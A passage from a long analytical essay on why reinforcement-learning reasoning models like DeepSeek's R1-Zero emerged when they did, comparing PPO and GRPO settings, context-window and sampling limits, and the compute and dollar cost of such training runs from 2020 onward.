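The outcome of a long answer is also harder to predict. DeepSeek points out that the value network has only the final reward to learn from, and that a model which revises its work may later contradict what it wrote earlier. For example, a model might make an arithmetic slip at token 500 and repair it at token 2,000. Most answers with a slip end up wrong, so it is reasonable for the network to lower its prediction at the slip, but this answer ends up right. At $\lambda=0.95$ the weights on tokens near the slip depend almost entirely on that prediction,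 while at $\lambda=1$ the eventual success counts in full.

*GRPO-λ* (2025) makes the same general point, that all the benefits of PPO's value network depend on its being reasonably accurate.

PPO may discourage long answers because of the penalty it normally uses to keep the model close to a reference copy. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the answer's length. If the penalty averages 0.0005 per token, a 200-token answer loses 0.1, while a 2,000-token answer loses 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective and averages it over the answer's tokens, so it doesn't grow with length. DeepSeek only suggests that PPO's penalty may limit answer length, and its comparison on MATH did not isolate this effect.

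### PPO on long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance took a model that had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitation and trained it with ordinary PPO on AIME problems and other hard questions. Its answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and its AIME score fell.

The second cause, besides $\lambda$, was that the researchers had started the value network from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it gave low scores to unfinished ones. The value network's predictions therefore rose as an answer went on, even without useful progress. Early tokens received credit for the rise, and the model learned to stop sooner. The researchers corrected this by training the value network on a fixed model's answers before reinforcement learning began, and by using $\lambda=1$ for its targets. Together, these changes raised the AIME score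 from 5.6% to 49.0%.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, give the strongest evidence that PPO was good enough. They trained Qwen2.5-32B directly from the base model with $\lambda=1$, a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, and no drift penalty. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with its own method:

| Training on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
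| DeepSeek | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (PPO) | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |

The differences are too small to show that PPO is better; on AIME, the gap is a third of a question. Hu and colleagues also claim to have needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, so about 1,200 steps used nearly 10 million. If DeepSeek used batches of 512, as it did for R1-Zero, its 10,000 steps used about 5 million.

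Their tests of individual settings agree with DeepSeek's. With $\lambda=1$, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. With $\lambda=0.95$, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. For a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the drift penalty gave better results than applying it either as PPO does or directly in the objective.

Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including this one, divide each answer's update by its length. This division isn't part of PPO, and it creates the same bias towards long wrong answers as in GRPO. They found it in software that predates GRPO. Some of the growth in answer length in Open-Reasoner-Zero may therefore have come from the software.

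### Simpler methods in early 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues published some of the evidence against PPO's defaults in February 2024, seven months before o1. They trained models on human preferences, using learned reward models. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1.0$ and fell with each lower value they tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it either made no difference or helped slightly.

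They then compared the methods on conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one that people had preferred in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| PPO's token-level version of REINFORCE ($\lambda=1$, no clipping) | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
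| REINFORCE leave-one-out, four answers per prompt | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

All three simpler methods beat PPO, and the model trained with PPO also wrote by far the shortest answers. ByteDance saw a similar collapse in length a year later, but the cause may have been different, since the answers here were only a sentence or two long and the reward was a learned preference score. The experiment isn't direct evidence about mathematics, but it gave anyone using PPO in 2024 a good reason to try $\lambda=1$.

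Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that the choice of algorithm matters little once the settings are right. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that standard PPO performed about as well as GRPO in its small-scale reasoning experiments. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an exception on PPO's $\lambda$ setting. In its PPO runs on four to eight problems, training was stable with $\lambda$ below 1 and unstable or much slower with $\lambda=1$. This does not contradict the other results much, because the models had already learned long reasoning from R1 and the runs aimed to shorten their answers, which the lower setting did in about forty steps. Noise may also matter more with so few problems than in a large run.

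### Repairs to GRPO

GRPO did not work well straight out of the box either. At ByteDance, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, close to the 27.2% that Zeng and colleagues got from the same base model. They then added changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024, average of 32 runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36% |
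| Raise the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The researchers added the changes one at a time, so the gain from each depends partly on those before it. The largest gain came from the last change, which was to keep sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers, because GRPO learns nothing from questions that don't. The final score is three points above DeepSeek's 47%, a difference of about one question.

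ByteDance's researchers raised the clipping limit because it holds back rare tokens. A token with a 90% probability can rise to near certainty without reaching the limit, but one with a 1% probability is no longer reinforced once it passes 1.2%. If self-checking starts with an unlikely word, the limit slows its spread. But the limit resets each time the model samples new answers, and a token that gained the full 20% each time would go from 1% to over 90% in 25 rounds. R1-Zero sampled new answers 650 times. DeepSeek also used a far looser limit for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, with $\varepsilon=10$, which allows a token's probability to rise elevenfold. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low limit stops many tokens from being learned, while a high one can make training unstable. The difference in limits could account for part of the gap between ByteDance's first run and DeepSeek's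 result.

Liu and colleagues made a smaller fix, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. This leaves PPO's clipped objective with the group's average reward as the baseline, so apart from the clipping it is a return to REINFORCE. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes all such variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed.

On a small model, the repair shortened wrong answers without raising scores. Liu and colleagues also used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3% with the same prompt template. That is a large gain from such a simple rule, but the model answered each of the thirty questions only once, and the base model was unusually strong at mathematics.

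### Missing methods and misleading defaults

The reasoning jump seems to have required no algorithm that was unknown before 2024. REINFORCE dates from 1992, the formula containing $\lambda$ from 2015, PPO from 2017 and the leave-one-out baseline from 2019. Hu and colleagues matched DeepSeek's result on the same base model with PPO, using a value of $\lambda$ that anyone could have chosen in 2017. The changes in DAPO raised the score by twenty points, but they only handle cut-off answers sensibly, adjust a limit and skip uninformative questions. The last of these was not strictly necessary, since Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% without it, though with more than seven times as many training questions and four times as many sampled answers to each.

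The main weakness in this argument is that all these runs took place in 2025. Hu and colleagues knew the result was possible and had a score to aim for, so they had reason to keep adjusting a run that went badly. A team in 2022 would have had to find the right settings without knowing whether any would work.

Default settings could have hidden the effect from such a team. Anyone who took standard PPO software, started the value network from a reward model and let a strong language model write long answers could have watched the answers shrink and the scores fall. The natural conclusion would have been that reinforcement learning damages reasoning. The drift penalty made this more likely, and it was also a sensible default at the time. With a trained reward model, removing the penalty tends to make the text incoherent, as Ahmadian and colleagues note. When a program checks the answers, there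 is less to protect against, and Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty for that reason. The ByteDance team behind DAPO dropped it because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. (The penalty could still matter in some set-ups, since ReFT and Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs broke down without it. Their models were small, and noisier updates may have played a part.)

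But the defaults don't explain most of the small published gains. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration and Shao and colleagues used GRPO, neither of which has a $\lambda$. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration did as well as PPO or slightly better. All these groups also trained on fairly short answers, where a $\lambda$ of 0.95 would have done much less harm. Teams misled by the defaults most likely never published, so it's impossible to say how many there were. Anyone who suspected the settings could also have found the remedy easily, as Ahmadian and colleagues showed by trying four values of $\lambda$. Bad defaults could plausibly have confused a determined laboratory for some months, but they seem unlikely to have held back the whole field for years.

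## Long outputs and fast sampling

PPO's usual settings do the most harm on long answers, and R1-Zero's answers could be far longer than the 1,024 tokens allowed in ReFT and DeepSeekMath. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If the method needs answers that long, the context windows of models from 2020 to 2023 may have been too short for it, however capable the models were. Slow sampling could have made it impractical even for a model with a long enough window.

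### Why the model needs room

An answer that hits the token limit before its conclusion earns no reward, so a tight limit trains the model to finish early. Checking and revising also use tokens, because a model that switches approaches has to write out both.

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 competitions. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting over sixteen GPT-4o answers barely helped, although together they used more tokens on average than one R1 answer. The two models differ in many other ways, but *s1* (2025) reports the same pattern with a single starting model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of long reasoning, remained more accurate than majority voting over the original model's answers.

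DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's performance and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum length. It did not run a comparison with the old limit, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) similarly reports that the reward levelled off as more answers reached a limit of about 31,000 tokens.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) tested the length limit more carefully. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's answers, and first used a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model's AIME 2024 score fell, then took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to return to its starting level of about 55%. When they raised the limit to 16,000, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps and the score rose to 62%. The old limit had limited the model's score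 even though the average answer was only half that long, presumably because the hardest questions need far more tokens than the average. Starting directly at 24,000 gained little and took much longer, so the 8,000-token stage was still worth running.

### What the older models could hold

The question and the answer must both fit in a model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once.

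| Model | Released | Context window at release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 tokens; 32,768 in a version with limited access |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 4,096 tokens |

DeepSeek's mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens, so questions take up little of the context window. But none of these models could have written a 65,536-token answer, and only the larger version of GPT-4 came close to R1-Zero's first limit.

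A laboratory could lengthen the context window with further training. GPT-3 learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, so a longer window would have required learning new ones. Meta's LLaMA models encode position with a formula, and in June 2023 researchers at Meta extended LLaMA's window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with at most 1,000 steps of extra training.

### How much of the gain survives a shorter limit

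Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, cut off six recent reasoning models at different lengths. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

| Limit | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 73% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 44% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 19% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 22% |

These figures overstate the problem, because the models had learned to write long answers and the limit cut them off. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Google's Gemini solved 67% of a set of AIME problems with no written reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short. A model trained under a limit would learn to finish within it.

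Zeng, Hua and colleagues also trained models that way. They gave Qwen-8B, which already reasoned at length, a limit of 4,096 tokens during training and a reward that favours concise reasoning. With a limit of 8,192 in testing, it still solved 33.3% of AIME 2025, using an average of 3,276 tokens instead of 7,737. Its MATH-500 score rose from 89.2% to 94.2%, with an average of 1,462 tokens. The original model was clearly running into the test limit, so its scores understate its ability. Large commercial models held to about 2,000 tokens also did respectably, with Claude 4.6 Opus solving 30.0% of AIME 2025 and 93.2% of MATH-500.

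So 2,000 tokens are enough to solve most MATH problems and roughly a third of AIME. This evidence is limited, because all these models first learned to reason at length and then learned to do it in fewer tokens. A base model trained under a tight limit from the start might never discover the same reasoning habits, and nobody seems to have published that experiment on a large base model.

A limit of about 8,000 tokens looks much less restrictive. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports an average score of 44.0% over five mathematics tests with a training limit of 8,000 tokens and 44.4% with 12,000. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), answers in the DAPO run settled at around 5,000 tokens, although the limit was 16,000. That run still slightly outscored DeepSeek's own run on the same base model.

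Some researchers doubt that length itself improves reasoning. In *Logic-RL*, one model became more accurate as its answers got slightly shorter, while another's answers kept growing without any gain in accuracy. The paper concludes that length is probably a side effect of training. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that reinforcement learning often shortens answers, especially early on. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 39.6% on AIME 2024 and averaged 13,054 tokens per answer. When training discouraged needless length, the score was 45.2% and the average was 8,381 tokens. Much of what reasoning models write is padding, but even the shorter answers averaged about four times the length of GPT-3's context window.

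Easy problems need much shorter outputs. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that reached its best performance on GSM8K with only 256 thinking tokens, while even 4,096 were not enough on AIME. Groups that trained on GSM8K in 2022 and 2023 would therefore have had little reason to notice that length mattered.

The standard version of GPT-4, with a context window of 8,192 tokens, probably had enough room for a large and obvious gain on competition problems, though probably not enough to match R1-Zero's full score. GPT-3's window would have allowed a gain on MATH and very little on AIME, but the model was limited more by its weakness at mathematics.

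### Why sampling is slow

Training can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but sampling must produce them one at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must read all the model's parameters from memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Eight A100 chips can together read about 16,000 gigabytes per second, which limits a single answer to roughly 45 tokens per second. A 32,768-token answer would take twelve minutes, and the chips would use less than 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Writing many answers at once remedies this, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every answer.

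Memory limits how many answers a model can generate at once. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the model stores intermediate results for each past token in a *key-value cache*, which takes about 4.7 megabytes per token in GPT-3. After loading the parameters, eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each have about 290 gigabytes left, enough for thirty answers of 2,048 tokens but only one of 32,768. Long answers therefore slow sampling in two ways, because each one takes longer and fewer can be generated at once.

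A batch also takes as long as its longest answer. If the answers average 5,000 tokens and the longest runs to 32,768, the batch's slots are idle about 85% of the time.

### What made it faster

*Shared attention heads* shrink the cache. A model's attention is split into many parallel heads, which normally store separate results. In November 2019, Noam Shazeer at Google proposed that the heads share one set of results. This would have made the cache of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, 96 times smaller. Google used this design in PaLM in 2022, and the largest Llama 2 model shares each set among a group of heads.

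The other main advances were in software, or needed only a small helper model:

| Technique | Published | How it helps | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Computes attention with far fewer slow memory transfers | Up to 3 times faster training of GPT-2 |
| Continuous batching (Orca) | July 2022 | Replaces each finished answer at once, without waiting for the rest | 36.9 times the throughput at equal delay, on a GPT-3-sized model |
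| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together | 2 to 3 times faster on an 11-billion-parameter model |
| vLLM | June 2023 | Stores the cache in small blocks, so little memory goes unused | 2 to 4 times the throughput of earlier systems, Orca included |

The gains can't be multiplied together, because each was measured against a different baseline. The 36.9 figure comes from serving users who expect quick replies. During training nobody waits for each reply, so a laboratory could already have used large batches and would have gained less than that. FlashAttention mainly speeds up the training step, where the model processes whole answers, and speeds up generation less, where the model writes them one token at a time.

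### The size of the R1-Zero run

R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million answers come to about 27 billion tokens, assuming an average of 5,000 tokens each. DeepSeek plots the average length over the run but doesn't print the values. The best substitute is a set of answers DeepSeek sampled from a later model, after R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. These averaged 6,094 tokens for mathematics, 7,436 for code, 4,929 for science and 2,739 for logic. Weighted by the mix of questions in R1-Zero's training, the average is about 5,500 tokens, or 29 billion in total.

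This estimate could be too high or too low. R1-Zero wrote shorter answers for much of its training, but DeepSeek kept only correct answers in the later set, and wrong answers tend to be longer. The number of answers is also uncertain. If the run made only 1.6 passes over the questions that DeepSeek lists, it produced about 2.3 million answers and 12 billion tokens. The total was probably between 10 and 30 billion tokens, at most a tenth of the text that GPT-3 was trained on.

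If each of DeepMind's 3.4 million answers in 2022 had 150 tokens, the total would have been about half a billion tokens. Most of the increase in tokens since then came from longer answers rather than a larger number of answers.

### DeepSeek's rollout system

DeepSeek divided the work among four modules that ran on the same chips:

1. The rollout module sent questions to many copies of vLLM, which wrote the answers.
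2. The inference module ran the reference copy of the model over those answers, along with any reward models.
3. The rule-based reward module checked the answers while the first two modules were still running.
4. The training module sorted the answers by length, packed them into chunks of a fixed size with little wasted space, and updated the model.

After each of the stages that used the GPUs, the system moved the model out of GPU memory to make room for the next.

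In DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, some experts handle more tokens than others and can become bottlenecks, so DeepSeek made extra copies of the busiest ones. It also used a component that predicts more than one token ahead, which let the model do speculative decoding without a separate small model. DeepSeek says this greatly shortened the wait for the longest answers.

The run's timing shows why that wait mattered. It took about 198 hours and sampled 650 times, so each round of sampling and training had about 18 minutes on average. An answer that ran to 32,768 tokens would have had to come out at 30 tokens per second just to fit, and one of 65,536 tokens at 60. (Later rounds presumably took longer than the average.)

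### Preconditions or savings

None of these techniques needed a new kind of chip. A laboratory with its own engineers could have built most of them before they were published. OpenAI, for example, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, so it needed efficient sampling years before vLLM existed. It has said little about how its system worked, so outsiders can only guess how far it was ahead of published methods.

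Chen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes about 80% of the time in this kind of training. If a laboratory's sampling had been five times slower than DeepSeek's, a run like R1-Zero's would have taken about five weeks instead of eight days. The laboratory would have run fewer experiments and spent more money, but a company willing to pre-train a model for months could have waited.

Memory was a harder limit for a model built like GPT-3, because an eight-chip machine could hold only one 32,768-token answer at a time. Generating more at once would have required shared key-value heads or a much shorter limit. At 4,096 tokens per answer, about fifteen would fit. Moderate limits seem to preserve much of the gain, so a laboratory could have started with one and raised it after seeing an improvement, as Chen and colleagues later did.

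Outsiders gained more from the public tools, because few university groups could have written an efficient sampling system themselves. Still, sampling from small models was practical by August 2023, when the rejection-sampling experiments on LLaMA-7B produced about 750,000 short answers in ten GPU-hours. At the same speed per token, as many answers, each thirty times as long, would have taken about 300 GPU-hours, or somewhat more because of the larger cache.

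## What the training cost and who could have paid for it

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for sale in China. *DeepSeek-R1* converts the time into dollars at $2 per chip-hour, an assumed rental price, and does the same for the later work on R1:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
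| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

For an earlier attempt, the figure that matters is R1-Zero's $202,000, but it covers only one successful run.

The largest omitted cost is pre-training the base model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 2.66 million H800-hours. At the same rental price, that is $5.3 million, or 26 times the cost of the R1-Zero run. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and scaled up because the results looked promising. It doesn't give the cost of those trials or of the smaller models that failed.

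Salaries are missing too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of that cost.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. At those ratios, R1-Zero and the experiments behind it would have cost between $0.9 million and $2.1 million. DeepSeek may have needed to spend less because it knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible, while a team in 2021 would probably have needed to spend more.

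### Two ways to count the arithmetic

The dollar figure can't be applied directly to 2020 because chips and prices have changed too much since then. A FLOP count is easier to compare and can be calculated in two ways.

The first starts from the chips. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the upper limit for the run is

$$512 \times 198 \times 3600 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \approx 3.6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

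Real training uses only part of that. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5–20% of peak speed in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Together, these ranges put the run between 3.6 × 10²¹ and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The second starts from the tokens, of which the run produced about 27 billion if the answers averaged 5,000 each. At the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter for writing a token and 6 for training on it, plus 2 for the reference copy to read it, the total is

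$$2.7\times10^{10} \times 3.7\times10^{10} \times 10 \approx 1.0\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Processing 10 to 30 billion tokens takes 0.4 to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, so the chips did between 1% and 3% of the arithmetic they were capable of. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training the same model reached about 23%, measured against a higher peak speed for lower-precision arithmetic.

Most of the gap probably comes from time the chips spent waiting. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller model, attributes low chip use in post-training to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation and small batches. Memory bandwidth usually limits sampling, but Epoch AI notes that it matters less for DeepSeek's model than for most, because the model's compressed cache makes arithmetic the limit on long answers. (The same design roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to write each token at these lengths,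 which would raise the second count to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.) For R1-Zero, waiting for the longest answers and moving models in and out of memory between stages may therefore have mattered more.

Soon after R1's release, before DeepSeek published these details, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that the run took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. He had to guess the batch size, and assumed 65,536 answers per step based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the actual number was 512. His FLOP total is more than the run's 512 chips could have performed in 198 hours, even at full speed. With the published batch size and number of steps, his formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. His dollar figure was only five times too high because he also overestimated the chips' efficiency, assuming it would be about the same as in pre-training.

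Measured in FLOP, then, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 0.3% as much computing as its base model. In chip-hours the figure is about 4%.

### The same run on a model the size of GPT-3

GPT-3 is *dense*, meaning that all 175 billion of its parameters are active for every token, so the same 27 billion tokens would take

$$2.7\times10^{10} \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 10 \approx 4.7\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

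The reinforcement learning run would take about 550 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). That is nearly five times R1-Zero's total and about 15% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's pre-training took several thousand petaflop/s-days, while the largest GPT-2 took tens.

These figures assume a longer context window than GPT-3 had. Answers averaging 1,000 tokens would have fit in GPT-3's window, and the run would have needed only a fifth as much computing.

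The cost depends on the chip, its rental price and how busy it stays. The last two columns below show the cost if the chips reached 10% of peak speed, which would be a good result for this kind of training, and if they reached only about 3%, as DeepSeek's probably did:

| Year | Chip | Peak speed (10¹² FLOP per second) | Price per hour | Cost at 10% | Cost at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | 130 | $2.50 | $2.5 million | $8.4 million |
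| 2022 | A100 | 312 | $1.70 | $0.7 million | $2.4 million |
| 2023 | H100 | 989 | $3.00 | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |

The prices are rough. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) lists GPT-3 at 3.55 million V100-hours and $9 million, or about $2.50 an hour, in a table based on an unofficial compilation. The 2022 price comes from Cottier and colleagues' figures for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3 that took 1.16 million A100-hours, worth $1.99 million at cloud prices. The 2023 price is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for slightly later years.

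Companies that own their chips pay less than this. Cottier and colleagues count only electricity and the hardware's loss in value during a run, and find that rental prices give totals about twice as high on average. The choice of method can make a larger difference for individual models. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4 at $40 million, while the geophysics review lists it at $224 million. They estimate that buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million, so a company with no large cluster faced a much higher barrier than the cost of one run suggests.

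### Who could have paid

In 2020, the run would have cost more than a quarter of GPT-3's estimated $9 million, and nearly as much as GPT-3 if the chips had sat idle as much as DeepSeek's did. OpenAI or Google could have afforded it, but they would have been spending millions of dollars on an idea with little evidence behind it, and the MATH and GSM8K datasets did not exist yet. A short trial with 1,000-token answers would have cost $0.5 million to $1.7 million, which would have been much easier to justify.

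By 2022 the cost had fallen enough that any organisation that trained a model of GPT-3's size could also have afforded the reinforcement learning. Cottier and colleagues' figures put the cost of training Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM at about $2 million each at cloud prices. OpenAI had far more to spend. It has never published GPT-4's size, but if GPT-4 used twice as many parameters per token as GPT-3, the reinforcement learning run would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.8 million at rental prices, at most an eighth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4's pre-training.

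Failed experiments would have added to the cost of the final run. At Denain and Wu's ratios, total spending would have been four to ten times that cost, or roughly $3 million to $25 million for a model of GPT-3's size in 2022, which is enough to make a company hesitate. A sensible team would have run most of its experiments on small models, as DeepSeek did with its 30-billion-parameter one, and so kept the total well below $25 million.

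For universities, the relevant year is 2023, when they could download Llama 2. A run of R1-Zero's length on the 7-billion-parameter version would have cost about $30,000 to $95,000 on rented A100s, and about ten times that on the 70-billion version. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $26,000 and calls this consistent with academic scale. So a well-funded group could have paid for the run on the small model but would have needed a grant or a company's help for the large one. A shorter run would have cost less. But with Llama 2 as the base model, the training would probably have produced only a narrow gain.

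### The cost of a strong enough base model

A few companies could have afforded reinforcement learning in 2020, and many more by 2022, but most of them had no base model that would have benefited much from it. Epoch AI similarly says that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good, cheap and fast base model. An equally good model would have cost more than V3-Base's $5.3 million in earlier years. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train and performed much worse, which it attributes to DeepSeek's better methods.

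In theory, OpenAI could have taken a cheaper route in 2020 by giving GPT-3 the kind of extra pre-training that Google later gave Minerva. One pass over Minerva's 38.5 billion tokens would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 13% of the computing used for GPT-3's original pre-training. Adding a full reinforcement learning run would have brought the total to about 28%, though that run would have used computing much less efficiently.

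*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how to divide a budget between the two stages. The researchers ran the whole pipeline in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations written as reasoning, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

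For a fixed total computing budget, the best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning was the one that solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. At small budgets, nearly all the computing had to go into pre-training, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

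They also fitted a simple rule to the early part of each run:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the score after spending $C$ on reinforcement learning, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$. Models with more pre-training started with higher scores and had a larger $B$. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

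Chess puzzles are very different from competition mathematics, and the largest model tested is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Still, the result fits the history. Reinforcement learning improves a weak base model less per dollar, so laboratories with limited budgets had a good reason to spend on pre-training first.

### How the budgets have grown

The first reasoning models cost little more to train than their base models. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 20% more computing and improved the models about as much as ten times the pre-training computing would have. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of this stage that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." DeepSeek's $202,000 falls between those two figures. Amodei added that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

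In May 2025, Epoch AI collected evidence on the growth in compute used for reasoning training. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage, and released o3 about four months after o1. Nvidia spent 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. At the 3% reached in R1-Zero's training, the total would be about 10²² FLOP. Microsoft used under 10²⁰ FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning, but that model had first learned from the written reasoning of o3-mini, so the low figure is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to discover such reasoning.

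Epoch AI pointed out that tenfold increases every few months couldn't last. It expected that reinforcement learning would soon use as much computing as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute overall. xAI seems to have reached that scale quickly. Its model Grok 4 was trained on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and a chart it presented in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning taking about as much computing as pre-training. Laboratories tend to keep such figures confidential, so estimates of how they divide computing between the two stages for 2026's frontier models are mostly guesswork.

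In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the model's score on the AIME test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as training compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

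Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training while it used only a small share of the compute. If the reasoning stage takes 1% of the pre-training compute, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that companies had scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training, and that they can't afford another increase of that size. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

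His forecast is less certain than his reading of the charts. The slopes come from one type of mathematics test and one company's models, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Better problems or algorithms could also raise the gain from each FLOP. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the early progress may have come from such improvements rather than from compute.

The slow returns also mean that a smaller training run in 2022 would have lost only part of the gain. If a hundredfold increase in compute adds 33 points on AIME, cutting compute to a tenth loses only about 16. The lowest score on OpenAI's o3 chart, 26%, took about a thousandth of o1's final compute. A laboratory with a base model as good as o1's could have seen a clear gain for far less than a full run cost, so the cost of reinforcement learning alone is a poor explanation for OpenAI's delay after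 it had GPT-4.

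## OpenAI's path from Q* to o1

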